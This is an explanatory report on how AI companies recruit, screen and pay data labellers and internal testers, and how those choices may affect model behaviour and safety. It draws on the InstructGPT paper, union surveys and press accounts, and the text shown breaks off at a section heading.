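# How AI companies choose data labellers and internal testers, and what the choice does to model safety

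## What labellers and testers do, and what the claim about them says

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including abusive or false ones, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. To turn it into an assistant, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay people, called labellers, to write examples of good answers and judge the model's own. Before release, other people, called testers, test the model for failures. Critics hold that how companies choose labellers and testers affects which failures safety teams notice and how the finished model behaves.

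### The two jobs

A labeller is paid to write, rate or compare model answers for use in training or evaluation. Research papers also call labellers annotators or raters. Many work through a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages them for an AI company. The labellers on one task are called its pool. They follow guidelines, which are written instructions on what to look for and how to judge it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of this work at OpenAI, where the researchers built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, hired on the freelance site Upwork and through the vendor Scale AI, wrote answers for the model to imitate. They also rated single answers, from 1 to 7 for overall quality and yes or no on points such as whether the answer gave harmful advice, and ranked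 between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, which are choices of the better of two answers, so one person's ranking for one prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Companies have since turned more to labellers with professional expertise, but these kinds of task remain standard.

Testing is less structured than labelling. An internal tester is an employee or contractor who tries a model before release and reports to the company, sometimes just by using it for everyday tasks and noting what looks wrong. A red teamer, inside or outside the company, deliberately tries to make the model produce harmful behaviour. An external evaluator belongs to an outside organisation with access to the company's model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six red-teaming exercises and identifies three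 types of team: hand-picked experts, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and other language models.

A label can go into training along with thousands of others without anyone reading it again, but a test report affects the model only after someone at the company reads it, believes it and acts on it.

### Where human judgement enters training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers' judgements shape the language model through a second model, called a reward model. For InstructGPT, labellers first wrote answers, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train the reward model to score any answer by predicting how much the labellers would like it. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no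 labellers. The language model produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training procedure adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The choice of labellers could matter so much because the reward model turned the preferences of about 40 people into a way of grading answers that none of them had seen.

Less obviously, people also choose the prompts, write the guidelines, decide what to do when labellers disagree and evaluate the trained model. At OpenAI, the team that had supplied the training data also carried out the main evaluations. If labellers have a blind spot, they will probably miss the same problems when they evaluate the model.

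Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For each pair of answers, it makes the preferred one more probable and the other less so, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The labellers' choices matter no less than in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice developers would like to reuse public sets of comparisons instead of gathering new ones. A developer who does that relies on labellers whom someone else chose for another purpose. With either method, a company can also replace the labellers with an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers.

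### The claim, link by link

The critics' claim is really a chain:

1. The way companies select labellers and testers yields a pool that does not represent the people who will use the model or live with its effects.
2. People from different backgrounds judge the same answer differently.
3. Training carries the difference into the model.
4. The choice of testers decides which failures the company finds and acts on.

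Each link needs its own evidence. Showing that a pool is unrepresentative requires a count of who is in it and a statement, often omitted, of whom it should represent. Showing that background changes judgement requires people from different groups to rate the same items under the same guidelines, with enough ratings to distinguish differences between groups from variation within them.

Evidence for an effect on the model is harder to get. Ideally, a researcher trains two models identically except for the pool and compares how they behave. Observing that a finished model leans one way doesn't show that the pool caused it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but they say the exact cause is unclear.

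The right way to compare testers is to give different teams the same model, time and access, then track what the company does in response to their reports. The public evidence falls far short of this. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowd testers worked under time limits and tended to stick to risks where an attack was easy, while experts had fewer limits and explored other risks in more detail. Because the groups differed in both their members and their working conditions, nobody can tell from these cases how much the choice of testers mattered.

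Labellers and testers affect a model's safety in separate ways. A skewed pool of labellers changes a model only if the skew affects their judgements and training carries that effect into the model. If the effect at each step is small, the effect on the model will be very small. Testing doesn't depend on these steps, so a company could recruit an ideal pool of labellers and still miss a serious failure because nobody on its test team thought to look for it.

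### Where the claim comes from

Much of the claim about labellers comes from the people who built the training method. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model followed the preferences of three groups. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, and most of them had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the labellers clearly did not represent everyone the models would affect. A year later, Casper and colleagues discussed labeller selection, unrepresentative demographics and amplification in training together in a single paragraph.

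In 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked a broader question in a *Science* essay titled "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as arguing against a narrowly technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which treats the risks of an AI system as part of the social systems around it. The summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) stresses accountability and the values of a diverse set of stakeholders. Their argument is about who sets the agenda for a whole field, and the four-link chain applies the same worry to particular jobs, where one can at least try to measure it.

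The essay was part of a wider effort that included a meeting in November 2023 between AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. Lazar helped to organise the meeting, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records. An objection to the broader meaning of "safety", in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, was that lumping different concerns together exposes them to toxic political argument and hurts their chances. Nelson replied in the same article that the term had covered a mixture of issues from the start and that others were now trying to narrow it.

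*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) takes the claim further, arguing that culture and context shape preferences so thoroughly that every approach to alignment aims at some narrow group. If so, a better choice of labellers changes whom the model suits but cannot make it suit everybody, as Ouyang and colleagues had already conceded.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can accept that the pools are unrepresentative and still doubt that it matters much, because labellers follow guidelines. If the guidelines are detailed enough, two very different people may give the same label. Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice, and in 2023 they knew of no public research into its effects. Training methods may also matter more than who does the rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues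 found stronger effects from technical choices, such as how to combine conflicting ratings, than from which group did the rating.

The InstructGPT study also offers some evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI hired a second set of labellers who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team did. The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%, so they had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the second set of labellers came from the same vendors as the first, and the five groups came from a single team. Neither test included people the vendors never reached or focused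 on answers where labellers' backgrounds might matter.

Working conditions could also skew the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long stretches of stressful or distressing labelling may shift labellers' preferences, possibly in the same direction for many of them. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet. If they are right, even a representative pool of labellers could produce skewed labels.

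### Noise, disagreement and selection bias

Suppose a user asks for a joke about people from a certain region, the model writes one about their accent, and labellers must say whether it is offensive.

If a tired labeller clicks the wrong button at the end of a shift, the error is noise. Slips like this go in both directions, so with enough labels they largely cancel out. Real disagreement occurs when careful labellers have different standards. For example, two labellers may read a joke about an accent carefully, and one finds it harmless while the other, who grew up with the accent, finds it insulting. The joke is then a contested item, and collecting more labels will show how opinion divides but won't resolve the disagreement.

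Selection bias is a systematic difference between the people a company chose and the people they are meant to represent, caused by how it chose them. Suppose 60 in 100 future users would find a joke offensive, but only 30 in 100 people in the labelling pool do (the figures are invented). A majority vote of the pool would pass the joke. Ten times as many labels from the same pool would give the company more confidence in that verdict, but it would still be wrong about the users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly argue that when labellers are tired or distressed, independent errors around a stable target average out but a persistent shift in one direction remains.

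In practice the three are hard to separate. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and their disagreements could be slips or differences of principle. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so for those there is no way to tell whether a given label reflects a slip or a principle.

### Biased by what standard?

The invented figures settled something that real cases leave open, namely that the labels ought to reflect the views of future users. Without some such standard the word "biased" has no definite meaning. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that labellers might play, and each sets a different one. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority,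 as a sort of small legislature whose decisions bind the company because its members represent the public. The role affects nearly every choice in the process:

| Role of the labellers | Whom to choose | Typical question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels | A majority verdict usually suffices |
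| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Look for agreement among labellers | A majority verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks fits | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks fits | Depends on what counts as fair |

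If the job is to say whether the accent joke breaks company policy, a pool like OpenAI's is fine. OpenAI's pool had some 40 contractors, mostly English speakers from two parts of the world, whom the company chose partly because they agreed with its researchers. That agreement is the qualification the work requires, and it isn't a defect that hardly anyone in such a pool has the accent. Coyne says that complaints about representation are misplaced under the extension model.

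The same 40 people, giving the same labels, would be a badly biased pool if they were deciding on the public's behalf whether the system should tell such jokes at all. The company did not choose them at random, and they do not resemble the public. It also preferred people who agreed with it, so their decision would lack the independence needed to give it weight.

Under the evidence model, the right pool of labellers depends on the question. If the question is what the public thinks of the joke, the pool should roughly mirror the public. If the question is whether the joke does harm, Coyne argues that a wide range of labellers matters more than correct proportions, since people who could suffer a harm may be the only ones able to foresee it. The same reasoning supports demographic matching, the practice of having members of a group rate or test for harm to that group.

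A company might answer every complaint about its labellers by saying that it only wanted them to extend its own judgement. This is a good answer for tone of voice, where Coyne largely accepts it, but a much weaker one for harm. Coyne allows that designers may want to track the community's standards, in which case the pool of labellers has to be good at tracking them. OpenAI set out to hire labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which is hard to reconcile with wanting only its researchers' own opinions.

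Coyne writes only about labelling, but red teaming fits most naturally under evidence about facts. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the failure is real whoever the tester is. A test team therefore needs enough variety and skill to think of the attacks and mishaps that matter, and a team could match the population exactly and still lack that variety and skill.

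## How companies recruit and organise labellers

AI companies often let someone else choose their labellers, whatever the role. A Guardian investigation into the people who train Google's AI opens with Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas. In the spring of 2024, a recruiter messaged her on LinkedIn about a vaguely titled writing job (reposted in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). The Nation (2025) describes her as a subcontractor at GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Japan's Hitachi that supplies raters to Google.

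### From the AI company to the worker

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives the fullest account of the steps in between. AWU-CWA is the union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and at its contractors. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, such as Cynet and Digitive. The count of seven comes from the union's confidential records, so outsiders can't check it. Nobody outside Google knows how many people work this way. The Nation reports an estimate, from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters, of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

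The AI company sets the rules for judging answers. Google used to encourage raters who lacked the expertise to judge a specialised answer to pass it to someone better qualified. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. This changed who judged medical and scientific answers without Google hiring or firing any raters.

The vendor turns the rules into training and targets, sometimes badly. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that training barely existed. Raters still had to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that did not cover many of the answers they saw each day. Vendors tighten time limits when they compete for contracts. A Digitive worker recalled the head of the Google rating projects telling staff to work faster because the firm had not yet won the project.

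Vendors check labellers' work in different ways. Telus, which also supplies raters to Google, scores its workers each week on quality-control tasks. On Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, labellers review one another. One former Outlier worker, a business expert, recalled that a reviewer with no business background had marked down one of their answers. Managers suggested doing more good work to raise the average instead of hearing an appeal.

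Both vendors and their clients can remove workers. Vendors' software flags people who miss a target, and 31% of the workers in the union's survey had been suspended, nearly always without pay. One Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a friendly manager stepped in, and concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension. The client can also end a project. Goreja (2025), citing a *Wired* investigation, reported that more than 200 of Google's contract raters lost their jobs without warning in the summer of 2025. Some heard that the project was in a "ramp-down", according to Tom's Hardware, while others believed they lost their jobs because of complaints about pay and conditions. Both could be true, since a firm that shrinks a project still has to choose whom to drop.

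Google told the Guardian, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". The feedback could still affect them indirectly. One Telus rater described comparing results from two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side, and Google presumably uses such comparisons to decide which version to keep. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) also quotes Google's own report on the first Gemini models, whose developers trained reward models on human raters' preferences. Either other people supplied those preferences, or Google's denial covers only some of the ways raters can influence a model.

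A staffing firm knows whom it hired, but the researcher who trains a model on the labels may see only an identification number and a score. If a vendor starts recruiting more of one sort of person, the AI company can therefore easily miss the change unless it asks for a breakdown of its labellers.

### What workers may know and say

Workers, too, get little information from the rest of the chain. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that job postings usually leave out which AI developer is hiring, and that recruits must sign non-disclosure agreements. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about labelling satellite images and said they would love to know what the images were for.

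*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a model trainer who writes as circe, describes a friend, R, who produced mathematical training data for Outlier while at university. His projects had codenames such as Green Eggs and Ham, and he could not list the job on his CV. When he wrote to Outlier, bots answered within a minute. Outlier forbade workers to talk to each other on its platform. In its last message to him, the company said it had closed his account over a violation it could not describe.

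GlobalLogic also banned the use of social channels during working hours, two weeks after a survey circulated among its raters. According to The Nation, the ban ended most conversations about organising. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2024 report by Intercept Brasil that one platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Labellers who confer stop giving independent judgements, and a platform that explains exactly why it suspended someone shows cheats what to avoid. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task marketplace Mechanical Turk (MTurk), says the platform gives the second reason for its silence. Because of the restrictions, though, a rater who suspects that the guidelines reward a bad kind of answer can't easily find out whether colleagues have noticed the same thing, and may have nobody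 to tell.

### A survey of American data workers

Most of the numbers on working conditions in the United States come from the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study. Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it through social media and workers' networks.

Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents received pay for time without tasks. Just over half received no pay for taking the tests that qualified them for jobs.

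Other answers relate more directly to label quality. Among the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker gave the example of getting five minutes' pay to check a YouTube video that might run for three hours. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Only 13% said they were never given tasks they lacked adequate training for, while 20% said this happened several times a day.

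White people made up 80% of those who gave their race or ethnicity, and Black people 8%. Women outnumbered men by 52% to 39%. A third of respondents reported a disability, which is consistent with several saying in interviews that the job suits people whose health or caring duties keep them at home.

These percentages describe 160 people and can't represent the whole American workforce. Workers who follow a union's posts probably have more complaints than those who don't, and Alphabet's union could reach Google's contractors more easily than other companies'. The survey form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, was open only to adults living and working in the United States who had done data work within the previous six months. This narrowed the sample further by excluding labellers in Kenya or the Philippines, people who had quit a year earlier, and applicants who were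 never accepted. Workers who take their confidentiality agreements seriously may also have stayed away.

The survey is more reliable as evidence that a practice exists, since it doesn't take a random sample to show that some vendors leave qualification tests unpaid. The $15 median is weak evidence about specialists' pay, because the largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The share of independent contractors is also slightly uncertain, as it is 23% in one passage of the study and 19% in another.

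### The move to specialists

As models improve, companies need more labellers with specialist skills, such as the ability to tell whether a proof is valid. Few ordinary labellers can do this, though many can tell whether an answer is rude. According to Goreja, Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, who had advanced degrees or backgrounds in writing, teaching and creative work. Newer businesses that specialise in finding such people include Mercor, Surge (which runs DataAnnotation), Micro1, Handshake and Scale's Outlier. CBS News found recruiters looking for air traffic controllers, litigators, improv actors and venture capitalists.

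The Turkish news site Bianet put Mercor's annualised gross revenue at about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier.

One specialist, R, wrote mathematics questions for Outlier, each with a single final answer. He gave the model the question and the answer, and it tried to produce the reasoning. If it went wrong, R marked the first faulty line and corrected it. The model continued from his correction, and they repeated this until the whole argument was correct, usually after three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question. If the model solved a question quickly, Outlier judged the question too easy and paid R nothing for his time.

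Mercor advertises its selectivity and says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. Bianet says applicants join through a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers and analyses their filler words, speaking rate, cadence and enunciation. Bianet's claim that everyone on these platforms joins this way looks too broad, since circe describes R's entry to Outlier as two hours of unpaid onboarding and a one-hour webinar. On Reddit, people with doctorates and experienced AI workers complain that they can see no pattern in who gets hired.

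Mercor's low acceptance rate could reflect careful selection, or an easy application form that attracts huge numbers of people. It doesn't show whether the interview picks out people who judge answers well. A chemist's fluency in talking to an avatar has no obvious connection with her ability to find the mistake in a synthesis.

Mercor says its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average. Workers' accounts suggest that advertised rates can overstate what they earn. R's advertised $50 an hour covered writing questions, but half his tasks were reviews at $25, so if both took equally long, he averaged $37.50 before counting the unpaid hours. Victoria, a communications consultant who spoke to Bianet under a false name, worked through a broker on a project for a leading AI lab. The client cut the time allowed per task, and the project's workforce tripled. She had been billing 20 hours a week,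 but billed only three in total over her last two weeks.

Other specialists are content. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who works 30 hours a week through Mercor, told CBS News that she enjoys watching the models' writing improve. She spoke under her own name, while Victoria withheld hers because of her contract. Confidentiality terms make praise easier to attribute than complaints in testimony like this.

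A company that hires specialists may not use their expertise. A rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology, then given them the same work as people without higher degrees. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said workers were told to ask Gemini about anything they didn't know instead of researching it themselves. A label produced this way partly records Gemini's existing answer, however qualified the rater is.

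### xAI's tutors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the move to specialists abruptly. It ran a large team of "AI tutors" itself, about 1,500 employees and contractors according to Futurism. On the evening of 12 September 2025 it told at least 500 of them by email that it was cutting its general tutors, as Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* recounts. The message, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes, said the company no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions".

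When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post announcing that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The post invited applicants in science, finance, medicine and safety to help build "truth-seeking" AI. Doctors and finance specialists should catch more errors in their fields than generalists would. They might also be worse at noticing what an ordinary user would find confusing or insulting, but no published comparison of Grok before and after the change tests this.

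The reports about politics at xAI concern its instructions to tutors more than its hiring. A CBS News explainer cites a Business Insider investigation, which found that xAI had told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the chatbot's answers. According to the company's onboarding documents, Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and tutors should avoid answers that treat both sides of a debate as having merit when they do not. Tutors have to decide which debates those are, and they do so knowing the company's list of concerns.

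None of this shows that xAI picked tutors for their politics. It wouldn't have to, since a left-wing tutor who follows these instructions may produce much the same labels as a right-wing one. Tutors who strongly object to the instructions may leave, in which case the guidelines would also affect who does the labelling, but the number who left for this reason is unknown.

### Who drops out

Pay is the easiest filter to see. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025), a report by the news agency AFP, gives the lowest pay figure here, from a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms.

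| Work | Reported pay | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small data tasks, Colombia | 5 to 25 US cents a task | Worker's account | Dawn |
| Rating for Telus, United States | $12 to $14 an hour | Worker's account | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Rating for GlobalLogic, United States | $16 to $21 an hour | Press report | Futurism |
| Biology, Malay or coding in Spanish, Outlier | $30 to $50 an hour | Job listings | Dawn |
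| AI tutor, xAI | $35 to $65 an hour | Careers page | Futurism |
| Generalist, Mercor | $50 an hour | Job listing | CBS News |
| Psychiatry, Mercor | Up to $350 an hour | Job listing | CBS News |

When labelling pays $14 an hour in an American city, people with better offers go elsewhere, and those who stay often have a reason an ordinary job doesn't suit them. Higher rates attract professionals, but mainly those with time to spare. Bianet lists people going through layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and full-time workers adding a side job. Lawyers recruited this way may differ a good deal from lawyers in general.

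Companies also select labellers by country and language. Casilli, who interviewed workers in 30 countries, told AFP that labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and that most live in low-wage countries. Pools for particular models can look different. Anthropic's published 2022 pool, for example, consisted entirely of people in the United States. Platforms also recruit beyond English, but only for languages that a client has ordered. Outlier, for example, has listed work in Malay and coding work in Spanish.

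An interview that scores speech could screen out applicants even when they speak a language the company accepts. People who stammer, or who speak English as a second or third language, seem most likely to be rejected. An engineer who asked Reddit for help with Mercor's interview reported speaking English, French and Arabic. Neither one person's difficulty nor an overall acceptance rate can show whether the interview is biased.

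Hiring by credentials excludes people who have relevant knowledge but no formal qualification. That may be sensible for checking medical accuracy, but it works poorly for judging whether an answer about benefits or eviction would make sense to someone who needs it. The platforms do hire for some informal expertise. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, mentions chess champions and wine hobbyists, whose expertise a customer might pay for.

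Remote work with flexible hours is open to people with disabilities and parents of small children, whom an office job would shut out. But on crowded projects the work goes to whoever refreshes the page fastest. Pawloski described MTurk workers leaving their computers on and starting at three in the morning when well-paid jobs appeared. Someone with fixed shifts elsewhere can't compete with that. Anthropic selected even more strongly for availability in 2022 when, as Chalkidis notes, it chose the most prolific MTurk workers for its preference data.

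The last filter is tolerance of disturbing material. In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying and animals being tortured said that workers who opt out might have no tasks left.

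The interviews suggest that the workers who remain are a mixed group, not just thick-skinned people who might rate harmful answers too leniently. One Digitive worker, a former victims' advocate, volunteered for sensitive tasks because of that experience. Another, with complex post-traumatic stress disorder, found the material harmful but kept working for fear of dismissal. So the filter removes distressed workers only if they can afford to leave.

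For most of these filters, the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Surveys of workers leave out people who never became workers, and the firms that could count those people keep their applicant records private.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders could check some of this if developers published who their labellers were. Ilias Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies, covering about three years to 2025. He graded the information for each family on ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its labellers, from 0 for no information to 4 for complete information.

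| Model family | What the developer published about its labellers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | In 2022, the number, origin, age and education of its contractors and how it screened them; nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Anthropic's Claude | In 2022, recruitment sites and demographics; for Claude 3 and 4, a general statement about data work platforms |
| Google's Gemini | That it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data work; no figures |
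| Meta's Llama | For Llama 2, the tests that candidates took; no number of labellers and no demographics |
| Google's Gemma | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing |

Demographic figures for labellers are available for only two of the six model families, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and both sets date from 2022. Both pools were small and made up of young or middle-aged, highly educated people. Three-quarters of OpenAI's labellers were under 35, and 68% of Anthropic's were White. The figures are not a reliable guide to who labels data for either company now.

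Later documents give much less detail. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that it uses several data work platforms to engage and manage workers, who choose between outputs, evaluate answers and test for safety weaknesses. They do not name any vendor or give any facts about the workers themselves. Chalkidis found that OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation did not explain whether or how the company used human-collected data.

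He suggests that the decline has other causes besides commercial secrecy: companies now write more about reasoning and new abilities, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they rely more on data that models generate. Meta acknowledged that models generated most of the data for Llama 3's post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. This last explanation is partly right, but it can't account for the whole decline, because companies are still buying a great deal of human judgement. Mercor's revenue more than doubled in four months of 2026.

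The European Union's AI Act requires more documentation than companies have been volunteering. For systems classed as high-risk, Annex IV requires a description of the training data, including how the provider obtained, selected and labelled it. For general-purpose models, Annex XI covers the type and provenance of the data, how the provider curated it and any methods for detecting identifiable biases. Neither annex mentions labellers' backgrounds. A regulator might argue that the make-up of a labelling pool belongs under provenance or bias, but a provider could describe its labelling procedure in detail without giving anyone's country, age or first language. This documentation is also meant for regulators, not for general publication. The Act does require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of training content, but it does not explicitly require the summary to describe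 the people who labelled the data.

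## How screening and quality checks select for agreement

Companies want careful labellers, but they can't observe care directly, so they usually compare a candidate's answers with answers they already trust. If the question is whether a summary gets a date wrong, a candidate who disagrees with the trusted answer has probably made a mistake. On a contested item, such as a joke about an accent, a candidate who disagrees may have read just as carefully as anyone else. Both candidates lose a point, so the company can't tell from the scores who was careless and who held a different view.

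### How OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues list four criteria they used to screen applicants. Applicants flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and answers, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political text. The researchers compared these flags with their own. Applicants also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings. Applicants then replied to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

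The researchers looked for 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results.

Agreement with the researchers therefore counted directly in two of the tests, and indirectly in the writing test, which the researchers marked. OpenAI used only the question about topics and cultural groups to look for knowledge the researchers might lack. It asked this question because the law prevented it from hiring by demographic group, and it wanted a team that could together recognise sensitive material in many areas. An applicant could say they knew the insults common in Manila, but their agreement score would fall if they flagged one that the researchers had let through.

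Nineteen of the roughly 40 labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino (four people), 22% Bangladeshi (four) and 17% American (three). The survey can't show how screening changed the make-up of the team, because the appendix has no matching figures for the applicants who failed. The team's youth and high level of education could just reflect who was looking for work through Upwork and Scale AI.

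### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the effect of such a test could be. Suppose 100 equally careful people apply, of whom 70 share the researchers' standard and 30 do not. The test has 20 items. On 12 of them, every applicant agrees with the researchers 95% of the time and disagrees only by mistake. On the other 8, which are contested, applicants who share the standard agree with the researchers 90% of the time, and the rest agree 40% of the time. To pass, an applicant must agree with the researchers on at least 16 items.

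| | Share the standard | Do not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 70 | 30 |
| Average score out of 20 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Chance of passing | About 99% | About 28% |
| Expected number who pass | 69 | 8 or 9 |
| Share of the final pool | 89% | 11% |

The dissenters make up 30% of the applicants but about 11% of the pool, although they are no more careless than anyone else. If the company later gave the people who passed a similar test, the dissenters' share would fall to about 3%.

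If the company used only the 12 uncontested items, with a pass mark of 10, about 98% of each group would pass, so dissenters would still make up 30% of the pool. Someone answering yes-or-no questions at random would pass only about 2% of the time, so the shorter test would still screen out most careless applicants.

The result depends heavily on how many items are contested. If two were contested instead of eight, with the same pass mark of 16, about 97% of the dissenters would pass and their share would barely change. OpenAI's screening concentrated on sensitive material, where people's standards are especially likely to differ, but the company did not publish the test items, so outsiders cannot tell how closely its screening resembled the example.

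Screening out dissenters is not a flaw under Coyne's extension model. But OpenAI also wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and a test that marks down unfamiliar judgements is a poor way to find them.

### Did screening make the labellers more alike?

In the example, two people drawn from the unscreened applicants would give the same verdict on about 79% of the items, and two from the screened pool on about 84%. In the InstructGPT study, however, the screened labellers agreed with each other less often than the separate, unscreened group did, 72.6% of the time compared with 77.3%. The margins of error, 1.5 and 1.3 points, are too small to explain the gap.

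So these figures don't support the idea that screening made OpenAI's labellers think alike. They also suggest that people from the same vendors could reach ordinary levels of agreement without being screened.

The two percentages are weak evidence that the screening had no effect, though, because they measure agreement among labellers, whereas OpenAI had selected for agreement with its researchers. The two groups may also have judged answers of different difficulty. The screening may even have produced a more varied team, since the researchers asked about cultural knowledge and wanted a broad range of it. A proper comparison would give the same items to accepted applicants, rejected applicants and researchers, and report results for the contested items separately.

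In 2020 OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and used its researchers' judgements to train and select labellers. New labellers worked through a paid training set that, for some comparisons, immediately showed them which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The company kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. On the comparisons with the most researcher labels, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so labellers were not necessarily better than researchers at predicting a researcher's choice. But a check against one researcher's answers would have marked a colleague wrong on roughly a quarter of the items. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that an answer key can make their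 separate judgements look much more consistent than they were.

The other project was WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave applicants a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also did about 100 of the comparison tasks themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller. Labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

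Fifty-six contractors worked on WebGPT, but the five most active supplied about half the data. The ages and nationalities of all 56 would therefore be a poor guide to whose judgements the model learned from. InstructGPT's survey of its labellers has the same limitation, because it counted each respondent once, however many labels they had produced.

### Checks after hiring

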